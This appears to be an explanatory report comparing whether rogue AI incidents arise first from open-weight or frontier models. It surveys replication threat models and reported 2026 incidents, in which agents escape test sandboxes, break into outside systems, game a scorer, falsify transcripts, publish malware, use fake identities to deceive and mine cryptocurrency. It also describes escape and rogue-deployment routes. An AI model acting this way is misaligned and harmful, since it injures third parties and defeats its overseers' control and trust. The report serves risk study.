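# Whether the first rogue AI incidents are likelier to come from open-weight models than from frontier systems

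## Two views of where an AI emergency would start

Researchers who study how people might lose control of AI systems disagree about where it would happen first. Some expect it to start with the most capable systems, inside or close to the companies that build them. Others expect it to start with models that anyone can download and run on machines that no AI company monitors. The answer affects which precautions are worth taking, because a company can restrict, inspect or switch off a system on its own servers, but nobody can do that to every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

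### Open, closed and frontier models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model's output is useful. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone with the hardware can run the model and change it. If the developer keeps them private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service or a partner's. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source in the full sense would also include the training data and code, which most developers of "open" models hold back. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. For questions of control, the weights matter most, because a user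 who has them can run and retrain the model without the data or code.

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. In late 2026 these models are closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the latest from the three big US laboratories, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and customers cannot download any of them. The strongest open-weight models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Amazon's Ergo. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts Kimi about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

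Self-hosting means running a model on machines that one owns or rents, outside any model provider's service. It removes provider monitoring, which consists of the logs, automated checks and account controls that a company applies to the models it serves. For example, the French company Mistral serves its trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, but also releases the weights for others to download. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) that Mistral warns that the safeguards on its own servers do not automatically come with the download, and that whoever self-hosts must build their own.

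So monitoring depends on how somebody runs a model at least as much as on which model it is, and whether a model is open or closed doesn't always show whether anyone is monitoring it. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service may monitor its use. A closed model may have fewer safeguards than the public version. TecAdmin, for example, describes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic sells to verified organisations, as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer protections on cybersecurity and biology.

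Most of the worry concerns agents, which are models connected to tools (a web browser, a command line, an email account) and run in a loop, so that they act over many steps without a person approving each one. A rogue incident here is an event in which an agent takes consequential actions that neither its developer nor its operator asked for or would approve. It becomes an emergency when it is spreading or doing serious harm and ordinary incident response does not stop it.

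### The frontier-first view

The case for expecting emergencies at the frontier has three premises:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest models, and the strongest models are closed.
2. The developers of those models therefore see the warning signs first, while open-weight models still lack the abilities in question.
3. Frontier systems run in data centres, which their operators can shut down.

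The first of these is about where trouble starts. The other two explain why many people who accept the first are fairly relaxed about open models. They expect the world to get a warning, and they expect the system that causes it to be one that can be shut down.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (February 2026) is the latest in one writer's series of online posts arguing against this position. In August 2024 the writer spent a week at Constellation, a research centre where many AI safety researchers work, and asked several people who study AI control (methods for keeping a possibly uncooperative AI from doing harm) whether powerful open models were also a major source of the danger. Most were much less concerned about open models than about the laboratories. They usually reasoned that loss of control would appear first in a more capable closed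 model, and that the capability gap would leave time to deal with the open ones. The writer named this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem" and judged it the majority view. A handful of conversations at one centre, reported by someone who disagreed, is weak evidence about a whole field, but people who hold the view have since made the same argument publicly.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a version of the frontier-first view in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months. If companies manage to align their closed systems (that is, to make them reliably do what people intend) and open ones turn out dangerous, the closed systems will have those six months to warn people and prepare, and he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers even afterwards. He adds that people who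 hold a model's weights can use it but lack the computing power to improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. The argument depends on companies aligning their systems, and Alexander acknowledges that nobody currently knows how to do this. If they fail, the systems he relies on for warning would themselves be dangerous, and the emergency would still start at the frontier.

In an exchange reproduced in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI forecast *AI 2027*, accepts that a minor lab might in 2028 publish a model as capable as the one his scenario places in February 2027. He expects, though he is "not confident", that by then an "army of superintelligences" in the economy and the military would find and stop anyone who used it to build a weapon. The post's reply is that this would amount to worldwide surveillance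 of people who use open models, which no single country could impose and which *AI 2027* never describes. That seems right about the politics. But Kokotajlo's forecast also depends on an extremely fast takeoff at the frontier, and a reader who doesn't expect one has no reason to expect the army or the surveillance, only that frontier systems will be some months ahead of open models.

### Four objections to relying on the head start

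The same writer made the fuller case against the "labs problem" position in early 2025, raising four objections, each to a different step between a laboratory noticing something alarming and the world keeping it out of open models.

The first objection is that the laboratories had grown more secretive and more commercial, and that no strong rule obliged them to report what they saw. Even Anthropic's safety policy, which the writer thought contained the firmest disclosure commitments of any, promised only summaries of evaluations for models already deployed and nothing for models still in development. Some developers have since published accounts of incidents in 2026, including the July break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. This is evidence against the bleakest reading, in which companies would keep such incidents secret. It is weaker evidence about warning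 signs that harm no outsider, since a company can keep those to itself.

Even if a laboratory does report a problem, researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious control risk, so the report may lead to debate rather than action. When experiments in 2024 showed leading models scheming (pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge), specialists disagreed over whether the results were worrying at all, and senior policymakers barely reacted. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher on AI control, had written that August that he was not sure even good evidence of egregious misalignment would make developers slow down or withdraw a model.

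Even if the evidence is clear and one company stops releasing its models openly, the others need not follow. A single holdout is enough, because making one powerful model public creates roughly the same risk as making every model of its class public. In 2025 the writer could cite Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies committed to open release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued that openness makes unintended harm less likely because more people can examine the system. Later events have supported the objection that other companies need not follow. Alexander describes an open letter supporting open weights, signed by Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies.

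The last objection is that governments have not promised to step in. The industry fiercely opposed even a modest Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a useful restriction would have to hold in every country able to publish a strong model. Governments would have to put it in place within a head start of less than a year, which is little time even for one legislature. In September 2026 Mozilla noted that Washington had just debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Alexander replies that governments are much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so the first small disaster involving an open model would bring a ban very quickly. He is probably right that the politics would shift, but a ban on new releases would not remove the copies already in circulation.

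These objections are good reasons not to be complacent, but they give much weaker support to the claim that open models will be first. All four can be true even if every dangerous ability appears in a closed model months before it appears in an open one, because they dispute whether anybody would use those months. Somebody who thinks the first rogue incident will come from an open-weight model needs further premises.

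### The open-first view

Those premises concern the conditions under which people run open models:

1. When somebody self-hosts a model, no provider watches what it does.
2. Users can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it.
3. The operators are many, and some of them are careless or reckless.
4. The weights are already at hand, so a model does not have to escape from anywhere.

There is little dispute about monitoring. Stephen Casper, who works on the safety of open-weight models, says in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that there is no centralised, reliable way to monitor or moderate what these models do, and that users can trivially disable any safeguard outside the weights. For example, a filter that checks a model's output is a separate program, so a person who runs the model at home can leave it out.

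Safeguards inside the weights take more effort to remove, though often not much. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, which can teach a model to comply where its developer taught it to refuse. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. This matters more for rogue behaviour than for crime, because an operator may unknowingly have an agent that behaves worse than the one its developer tested.

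The number of operators matters because a rare event becomes likely with enough attempts. In April 2023 an anonymous developer took AutoGPT, an early agent program, called the result ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. Nothing came of it. People who hold the open-first view cite the episode as a sign that somebody will try anything that can be done with an agent. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChaosGPT was following its operator's instructions, and a rogue incident is one that the operator did not ask for. But it does show that some operators will run an agent without any of the precautions that would catch it if it went wrong by itself.

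Developers also can't recall weights once they publish them, and people keep finding ways to draw new abilities out of old models. Tests before release measure only what people can get out of a model at that time, so a model that looks safe at release may not stay so. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, no public recipe existed for training such a model to reason at length. By February 2025, researchers had published a set of about a thousand worked reasoning examples, and fine-tuning on a set that size takes little compute.

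### How a rogue agent would spread

Both views depend on an explanation of how an agent that misbehaves once could become an emergency. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published the standard one, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. It describes a population of AI agents that operate without human control and increase their own numbers. The agents start from a copy of a capable model, which might be stolen, leaked or openly released. They earn money, for instance through email fraud, and spend it on computing hardware to run more copies of themselves. They spread those copies across many hidden sites so that the authorities cannot shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale once agents are competent enough at each step.

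RepliBench, a test suite by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, is based on a similar account. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights (copying them out of the place where their owner keeps them), replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for a long time. The second ability illustrates the open-first argument. An open-weight model doesn't need it, because its weights can simply be downloaded, while a closed model has to get its weights past its developer's security before it can leave a working copy of itself anywhere else.

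Open weights remove one requirement, but a rogue model still needs the other three abilities, and a weaker model is most likely to fail at those. Size is also an obstacle. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte of memory, so each copy needs a large server with several specialised chips rather than an ordinary hijacked laptop. Smaller open models run on far more machines but are less capable. A frontier agent inside its developer's data centre already has powerful hardware and can do damage over the network without moving its weights, though the developer can still shut it down if somebody notices in time.

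The scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* adds self-replicating AI systems to Kokotajlo's forecast. They spread without human oversight from mid-2026 and cause constant crises, which push the great powers to cooperate earlier than in the original. The scenario shows how much a forecast of the whole period can change when it includes rogue copies spreading outside the laboratories, but it gives no evidence about how likely this is.

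### What would decide between them

The two views are easier to compare as a crude piece of bookkeeping. For either kind of model, the number of rogue incidents to expect in a given period is roughly

agents running × share that attempt something rogue × share of attempts that could succeed × share that nobody stops in time.

These factors show where the two sides disagree, but they can't be used to calculate anything because they are not independent (a more capable agent may also be better at avoiding notice). People on the frontier-first side think the third factor is close to zero for open models until some months after closed models have crossed the threshold. Those on the open-first side think self-hosting pushes the last factor close to one, and that the number of operators makes up for a low rate of success.

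Evidence could help answer several of these questions. The first is how much unwanted activity provider monitoring prevents, rather than only records for a later report. The second is whether open-weight models attempt unwanted actions more often than closed ones when they have the chance. Removing a model's refusal to help criminals may have little effect on how it acts when left alone. The third is whether any current open-weight model can copy itself onto a new machine and keep running, and how far such models trail the frontier on that skill, which may differ from their lag on general benchmarks.

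The answer also depends partly on definitions. If someone steals a closed model and runs it on rented servers, the incident starts with a frontier system, but from then on the model is in practice like an open-weight one. Incident records also over-represent models served by companies, because a company has logs to search, whereas a self-hosted agent could misbehave for weeks with nobody in a position to report it.

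The first rogue AI incident and the first emergency may come from different kinds of system. The first incident could easily come from a cheap open-weight model that disrupts a few servers until someone shuts it down, and the first emergency from a system capable enough to resist shutdown. Or the first incident could involve a frontier system that its developer shuts down within days, and the emergency could come months later from an open-weight model that no developer is able to shut down.

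## What counts as a rogue incident and where it originates

Determining which kind of model causes the first rogue incident requires deciding which events count and how to trace them to a model. An incident is rogue if neither the agent's developer nor its operator (whoever set it running and gave it a task) approved of what it did. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* identifies the same feature in cases that came to light in July and August 2026. Only some of the agents had escaped from a test environment, but all did things their developers and operators did not want.

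### Misuse and malfunction

In misuse, a person directs the harm, though the agents may behave exactly as they would in a rogue incident. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton predicted that attackers would soon deploy such groups of agents on purpose. Those attacks would be misuse, however little supervision the agents needed, because the agents would be doing what their operators asked.

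Outsiders often lack the facts to tell whether an incident was misuse or a rogue incident. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. This was misuse if somebody directed the swarm at that government, but a rogue incident if the agents got into its systems while working on some other task.

*Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment (where the AI does harm without a person directing it). Some cases do mix the two, such as when an operator tells an agent to make money and doesn't care how. But the distinction matters here because open-weight models suit criminals. Counting criminal attacks as rogue incidents would make open-weight models seem likelier to cause the first ones, even if no AI had got out of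 its operator's control.

A malfunction is a failure at the task or damage done by mistake, as when an agent misreads a folder name and deletes a customer's files. In a rogue incident, the agent takes unapproved steps toward some end, usually completing its task. This tends to be visible in the record of its steps, where it tries again, works around an obstacle or hides what it has done. An incident can involve both. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker AIs* recounts that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026, the agent attacked a real software project that it had wrongly taken to be part of the test. The agent chose that target by mistake, but it deliberately created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

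Public incident records don't separate rogue incidents from other events. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides harms into intentional ones, including misuse, and unintentional ones, including AI failures. The AI Incident Database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and 261 under a category that combines safety problems, failures and limitations, so it groups rogue actions with plain malfunctions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classifies events by whether they caused harm. *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces Governance* (2026), an entry in its AI monitor, labels a forecast about agents a "hazard" because the forecast reports no actual harm. Counting rogue incidents in any of these sources requires reviewing the individual cases.

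### Breaking in, breaking out and going further

Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking in is unauthorised access to a computer system, by technical means or by trickery, which human criminals also do routinely. Breaking out is getting past the barriers around an agent, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment for running tests). Sourbut says both have happened. He calls the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, hypothetical but perhaps not far off. A full escape would leave the AI running where its developer could no longer shut it down. In insider infiltration, an AI would work against an organisation that had trusted it and given it access.

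The Hugging Face attack combined the types of incident that have already occurred. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and then broke into other systems. Agents in the AISI tests, and in tests run by the evaluation company Irregular, didn't need to break out because they already had internet access. AISI provided that access deliberately, while Irregular did so by mistake.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls the stage between breaking out and full escape a rogue internal deployment. The model runs inside its developer's data centre, but without the safety measures the developer applies elsewhere. A research agent with direct access to its own weights might need only about twenty lines of code to start such a deployment. The developer could still shut it down, at some expense, because it knows where the data centre is.

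These categories fit closed models better than open ones. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer with an internet connection may never have set up a barrier for it to break out of. "Full escape" is also hard to apply, because the developer already has no control over copies of the model and only the operator can still lose it. A tally by type would therefore tend to show few breakouts by open models, however inclined they were to break out.

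Self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine and the copy can do the same, can occur in any of the four types. A person may order it. Researchers tell models to copy themselves to test whether they can, and a criminal might do so for profit. An agent could also copy itself unasked, for instance because a second copy would speed up its task or keep running after somebody switched off the original. Only unapproved copying is rogue. Experiments in which a person gives the order test whether a model can copy itself, but they provide little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted.

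If an agent copies its instructions and memory but not its weights, each copy still has to call a company's service for every step, and the company can cut off all the copies by closing accounts. An agent that also copies its weights doesn't have this weakness.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Several experts think "rogue" is the wrong word even for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them when they went looking for the answers to a hacking test. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compared the attack to asking a dog to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. If the dog runs to the park for a ball, its owner has underestimated how literally it would take the task. Mouzouni (2026), in *The "Rogue AI" Fallacy*, likewise holds that agents obey too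 well rather than rebel.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, takes "rogue" to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited. He finds no sign that OpenAI had prohibited its agents from hacking the government websites they accessed during data-gathering tasks, though their actions were unexpected. He thinks the word excuses the company. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a similar concern in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She says that if you ask an AI system to hack, it hacks, and that calling it "rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions that made this possible.

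The reply to Buckley and Mouzouni is that an agent doesn't need a goal of its own to be dangerous. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* compares the attack to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues that goal so relentlessly that it causes a catastrophe. That AI never abandons its assigned goal either, so if it hasn't "gone rogue", saying that an AI hasn't gone rogue is no reassurance. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the word fits behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. He said that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

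Following Hobbhahn, this report counts an incident as rogue if the people responsible would not have approved the agent's actions, whatever the agent wanted. This definition answers most of Higgins's complaint, because people can disapprove of things they never thought to forbid. A sandbox is a restriction anyway, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that the agent had no legitimate basis for reaching the open internet from inside one. In at least one case, a model also went against explicit instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private but posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

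Higgins's objection still has some force, because a company decides whether it "would approve" after the fact, when it has a strong incentive to say no. He suspects that OpenAI left hacking open to see whether the agents would try it. Even if he is right, a company can want to know whether its agent would break into a stranger's server without approving of the break-in. The suspicion matters more for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Higgins cites a press report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions by their models, some of which came from tests similar to red-teaming. Misbehaviour that testers sought and that affected nobody outside the test is not a rogue incident, so the total is a poor guide to how many there have been.

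The critics are right about blame. Calling an incident rogue doesn't excuse anyone, and an operator who gives an agent hacking tools and stops watching it is negligent. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames the software that lets a language model act on its own plans and the companies that leave it running unwatched for days. He locates the cause of an incident outside the model's weights, and there are several ways to do that.

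### Five meanings of "origin"

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, describes a "shell game" in which designer, deployer, business client and end user each pass on the responsibility, as Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, reports. The origin of an incident can shift in much the same way. It may mean:

- the developer, who trained the model
- the weights, which may be public or private
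- the agent software, which connects the model to its tools
- the operator, who gave the agent its task
- the host, on whose machines the model runs, and who can therefore watch it or switch it off.

The type of model and the type of operator can suggest different origins for an incident. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) names Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi K3, among the laboratories whose agents broke out of containment. If the agents ran on Kimi, the weights were open, but the operator was a leading AI company rather than the unsupervised hobbyist of the open-first view.

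For comparing the two views, it is most useful to define an incident's origin as the weights of the model that took the unapproved actions, and to state the host alongside. The weights determine whether others can run the same model, and the host determines whether anyone could have intervened. Outsiders may not know either. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions during the July break-in and could not at first explain who or what was behind them. When thousands of agents turned up on an abandoned German wiki, trading answers to a timed test, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported only that people believed they were OpenAI's.

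### Five hypothetical cases

| Case | Weights | Operator | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model runs in open-source agent software | Closed | The user | The model's provider |
| A company serves an open model and logs its use | Open | The company's customer | The company |
| Someone steals frontier weights and runs them elsewhere | Closed until the theft | The thief | The thief, or a firm that rents out servers |
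| A frontier agent spreads copies of an open model | Closed for the agent, open for the copies | A laboratory or customer, then nobody | The provider, then owners of other machines |
| A worm outlives its release by a person | Probably open | The person, then perhaps nobody | Owners of the infected machines |

An incident in which open-source software runs a closed model is not an open-weight incident, because every step passes through the provider's servers, where the provider can log it and suspend the account. Such an incident is easy to misreport, since a headline about an "open-source agent" would be accurate about the software. It supports the frontier-first view only if the model is also one of the most capable. An incident involving an old or small closed model would support neither view.

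If a company hosts an open-weight model that causes an incident, it counts as an open-weight incident, but it supports the open-first argument less than it seems to. That argument is based on the idea that incidents are likelier where nobody is monitoring the model, and in this case the company had the logs. The incident would be evidence about how open models behave and what hosts fail to stop, but only weak evidence about self-hosting.

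Redwood Research counts the theft of a model's weights as a rogue deployment in itself, because the model then runs without its developer's safety measures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a narrower definition, agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission", which seems to exclude cases where the thief knows what the agents are doing. By the definition used here, the thief becomes the operator, so attacks he orders are misuse, and a rogue incident begins only when the agent does something he wouldn't approve of either. That would count as a frontier incident, because better security at the developer could have prevented it and a ban on open releases could not. It would still weaken the frontier-first view's reassuring premise that developers can shut such systems down. If the thief published the weights, later incidents on other people's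 machines would count as open-weight incidents.

The case of a frontier agent that spreads an open model shows how both views could be partly right. The agent's own weights are large and well guarded, but it can download the open model from a public site. The frontier agent commits the first unapproved act, so someone asking which laboratory should have been more careful will see a frontier incident. After the developer shuts that agent down, only copies of the open model remain, so someone who has to clean up will see an open-weight incident. The agent hasn't replicated itself, since the copies run on different weights. Self-replication starts when those copies begin copying themselves.

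Whether the worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) counts as rogue depends on what its author wanted. If he built it to spread without limit, its spread is misuse, even if it continues after he has gone to prison. It becomes a rogue incident if it attacks targets he had excluded or keeps running when he tries to stop it. The weights would probably be open, because a worm that depended on a company's service would stop working when the company cut it off. Someone who dates the event from the worm's release will classify it as crime and see no support for the open-first view, while someone who dates it from the moment the author lost control may see the strongest support yet.

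### Three senses of "first"

If the Hugging Face attack counts as a rogue incident, the first one has already happened, and the only dispute is over which event came first and which model was responsible.

The first self-sustaining replication would be a separate threshold from the first rogue incident. Copies would have to make further copies at least as fast as people removed them, and pay for or take over the machines they ran on, without human help. METR concluded that agents inside four leading companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to shut them down, which suggests the two thresholds may be far apart. A person could also start self-sustaining replication deliberately, so it need not begin as a rogue incident.

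The first emergency also doesn't have to involve replication. A single frontier agent that did serious damage over the network before anyone could stop it would qualify, whereas weak copies mining a little cryptocurrency on neglected servers might sustain themselves for months without causing an emergency. There is also no agreed point at which ordinary handling has failed. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for international coordination, so governments could disagree about whether the first emergency had begun before they asked which model had caused it.

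## The incidents on record and the models behind them

If an incident counts as rogue whenever the people responsible for the AI would not have approved of it, many have already happened, mostly with closed models under test. The nine in the table came to light between December 2025 and August 2026 and are among the best documented. The table leaves out the agents on the German wiki, for example, because outsiders could only guess whose they were.

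| When | Model | Weights | Setting | What the agent did unasked | Who noticed, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Probably ROME, from a team linked to Alibaba | Open | Training | Mined cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine | A cloud firewall raised alerts, which the team first took for an ordinary security problem |
| January 2026 | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Test | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic, about seven months later |
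| February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Everyday use | Published an attack on a developer who had rejected its code | The developer, after the agent posted a link |
| Disclosed July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | Test | Attacked a real company, copied user data and deleted records | Anthropic, when it searched old test records |
| Disclosed July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | Test | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed | Anthropic, in the same search |
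| Disclosed July 2026 | Unreleased Anthropic research model | Closed | Test | Broke into outside accounts | Anthropic, in the same search |
| July 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Test | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI, after nine |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Test | Targeted real people and organisations, in one case with malicious code | An outsider flagged the code; the testers took at least several days |
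| Disclosed August 2026 | An OpenAI model | Closed | Test | Used credentials it had found to operate a real website | OpenAI, after at least several days |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is the most serious and most thoroughly investigated of the nine incidents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had switched off safeguards that its public products have. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never meant to release that model, and only a few of its staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, played a smaller part.

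Between 10 and 13 July the agents collected Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and used them to get further into the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They needed less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator-level access in several of its computing clusters.

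METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how so many agents came to take part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, supposedly isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then joined the attack. Many of these agents had been stuck from the start because their task told them to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the task OpenAI had given them.

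None of this suggests an intent to harm Hugging Face, though the company had the same clean-up to do either way. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it behaved fairly cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier:

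- By 26 May, agents in training runs were reaching the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an internal server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response had not yet grasped what the message board meant.

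According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The public learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, which announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about different activity inside its own systems. While investigating that alert on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation.

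OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since agents first got onto the internet without permission. OpenAI had logs, alarms and people on call throughout, but nobody recognized that several odd events were related until the victim's evidence made that possible.

The logs were also less reliable than they looked. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and had so much text to read that they left a lot of it to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the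 report notes. Even so, none of the other eight incidents has an outside investigation of comparable depth.

### Incidents found in old test records

Anthropic found its incidents by searching past transcripts. It began with about 141,000 from hacking tests in which it thought its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. But the search had missed a batch of transcripts, and in August, while assembling material for METR to examine, Anthropic came across a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found nothing else as severe.

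All four incidents began in the same kind of exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did because somebody had misconfigured the test. Seven runs went wrong, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

The models behaved differently from one another once they were online. Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was on a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after trying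 and failing to abandon its task.

Mythos 5 did the most damage. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to buy one with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay with. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened an account with PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It then published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

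In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. It withdrew that account after a longer investigation, although the transcripts had not changed. It now thinks Claude read the evidence selectively, in ways that let it continue, and was reckless about the consequences. A developer's short first account is therefore weak evidence about why an agent did something, even when the developer is being candid.

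Anthropic's numbers also allow a rough rate, which is rare in this subject. The first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. That rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because the total includes every run with a possible route to the internet, whether or not the model found real targets. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The recorded rate is probably low more because the opportunity seldom arose than because the models showed restraint.

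A similar incident involved an OpenAI model in a test that Irregular had connected to the internet by mistake. Transformer reports that the model appears to have exploited a basic security flaw and then used credentials it found to operate a real website.

The agent that invented fake identities during the UK AI Security Institute's tests was trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone pointed out that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It had noted at one point that it was on the real GitHub, so confusion about whether this was a simulation can't fully explain its behavior. The institute said it had not previously seen such clear autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting.

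### Three candidates for an open-weight incident

The strongest candidate is ROME, an experimental agent from a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper on how it built the model, describes the incident. Early one morning, the firewall at Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed it had misconfigured something or an intruder had got in, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the times with their own logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

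The agent had used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a hidden connection to a machine outside Alibaba's cloud. It had not been instructed to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. This makes the case odder in one respect than the closed-model incidents. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they had been given, and some of the models tried to stop those exercises. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. Mining cryptocurrency on a training server doesn't obviously help with a programming task. The paper calls the behavior an "instrumental side effect" of training, which describes it more than it explains it.

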